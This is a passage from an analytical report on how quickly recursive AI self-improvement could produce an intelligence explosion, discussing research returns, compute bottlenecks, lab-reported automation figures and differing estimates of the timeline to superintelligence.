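If ρ is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If ρ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Hanson's 1998 example of the engineer follows the same reasoning, but it relies on a guess about difficulty, whereas ρ can be measured.

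In the next table, the first doubling takes one month. This assumes that automation has already made research seven or eight times faster, because by one common estimate software efficiency has recently tripled each year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months.

| ρ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 4.5 years | 14 months |
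| 1 | The same | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 6 months | 11 days |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 3.3 months | 32 hours |

Each GPT generation is a thousandfold advance on the last, or ten doublings. With ρ at 2, the first doubling would have to take about 30 hours for all ten to fit into Vinge's 100 hours, which is some 180 times faster than the recent pace.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, combined uncertain estimates of ρ with three other quantities: how much research speeds up on the day machines take it over, how far software is from its physical limits, and how much less each extra researcher adds when many work at once. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than 12 months.

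### Experiments need chips

The model above treats researchers as the only input to research. AI researchers also run experiments, which use the same chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A million machine researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

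Under standard economic assumptions, an input's share of spending measures how much output responds to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stayed the same however many researchers there were, a thousand times as many researchers with no extra chips would do only ten times as much research, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The threshold for ρ would rise from 1 to 3. Better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lower the threshold again.

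Forethought considered both this objection and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and concluded that there are possible workarounds. For instance, developers could use a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in less time, or test ideas on small models. But discoveries that help only huge models are hard to make with small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but by only 1.5 a year at small scale.

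Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version of this would mean. Let T be the training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability, with

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. A software explosion would stop there until somebody built more chips. They also suggest an explanation for the pattern that is more favorable to an explosion. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large scales only because computing power kept growing, and they might find others if it stopped.

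Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Until someone measures this more reliably, the data are compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a fairly ordinary speedup.

### What the laboratories report

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a paper by Alan Chan and others, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. The figure had been 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

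If the machines finished their 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, they would have to do half of the work. The 26 per cent is therefore evidence that machines are moving into the research quickly, but only weak evidence that the research itself has sped up.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding tool came out. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about four times, and technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. The gain seems to be smaller the more closely a measure reflects useful work, and even the smaller figures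 are workers' own estimates.

OpenAI published a chart of what its median researcher spends on coding agents each day. According to Willison (2026), spending was near zero in February, reached about $150 in June and climbed to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it also raises the cost of whatever they discover.

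### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put such evidence into a single test. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is the same quantity as ρ, except that research here includes experiments as well as labour;
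- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index;
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises, which they take to be 6.5, the slope for training compute.

They set the first number at about 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been tripling each year. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would pass the test if a one-point rise in the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, raised its research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

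To see whether it does, they took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 and assumed that AI had given researchers no help at the start and a fourfold gain at the end. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that AI was not in a self-sustaining acceleration over this period, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. On METR's survey figures, the gain would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

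The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 makes it look. The 9 per cent is an average, which can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points was worth 19 per cent, which already passes the test. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate in their table has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. But research effort has probably grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

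Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

An acceleration might also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and machines can improve only one. Even if machines made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts* of this kind because machines do best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. For the same reason, they think machines may get much better at improving algorithms before they get much better at everything else. That would be the explosion in programming ability that Chalmers described, and it might never lead to superintelligence as defined in this report.

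### Good's phrase and a duration he never gave

Most of this literature includes the older argument, usually as a quotation from Good. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, introduces his paragraph as being about "the first smarter-than-human machine", a lower bar than Good set. It reports that some observers see AI researchers' use of AI as the beginning of Good's loop, while others see it as another useful tool, like the spreadsheet. Lermen (2026) credits Good with pointing out that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which is the part of his argument that has lasted best, and ends the quotation before the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

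Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's word "unquestionably" and disagree, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion. They define such an explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a stronger condition than Good's. They cite Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky but not Vinge.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan and others, has the most prominent authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The abstract puts Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks without naming him, and explains it as a process in which "years of advances are compressed into months or less". Readers may well assume that this timescale also came from Good.

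Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. The authors argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a machine can be copied, and that these machines would then help to build better successors. They think, from preliminary evidence, that this could overcome diminishing returns to research, but they do not claim that it will. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

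In November, the blogger jefftk (2026) wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that he was surprised by how little of Good's paper people use, as he had only ever seen it cited for a single paragraph. He quotes the sentence about the last invention, including its condition, and takes it as a reason to stop. If we are about to make our last invention, he argues, we have to get it right, and he thinks the companies are going too fast to do so. He also mentions that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, but this doesn't include an estimate of how long it would last.

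### Days, months or years

The argument that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks now depends on self-improvement loops that don't require training a new model, such as Yudkowsky's machine that rewrites its own code. The "or less" in the Chan paper allows for a gap that short, as Sotala did. Ord's minimum cycle time and Forethought's three months of training are evidence against such a short gap, though both would matter less if a machine could learn as it worked, without long training runs.

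People who expect the gap to last years have different reasons. Davidson's estimate of four years includes the run-up to human-level AI. Others doubt that the acceleration will come soon. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition has cancelled data centres worth $85 billion in three years, which would matter a great deal if chips are the bottleneck.

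Nobody has observed the gap. To time it, we would need to know when a machine reached human level, and people disagree about whether any has. The systems of 2026 beat human researchers at optimisation problems that the humans had between 8 and 40 hours to solve, but usually failed at complex debugging. Observers might therefore disagree about whether the gap has begun, depending on which result they count. Outsiders may also be slow to learn that a machine has reached human level. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 expected companies or governments to keep the systems with the most advanced research abilities increasingly to themselves.
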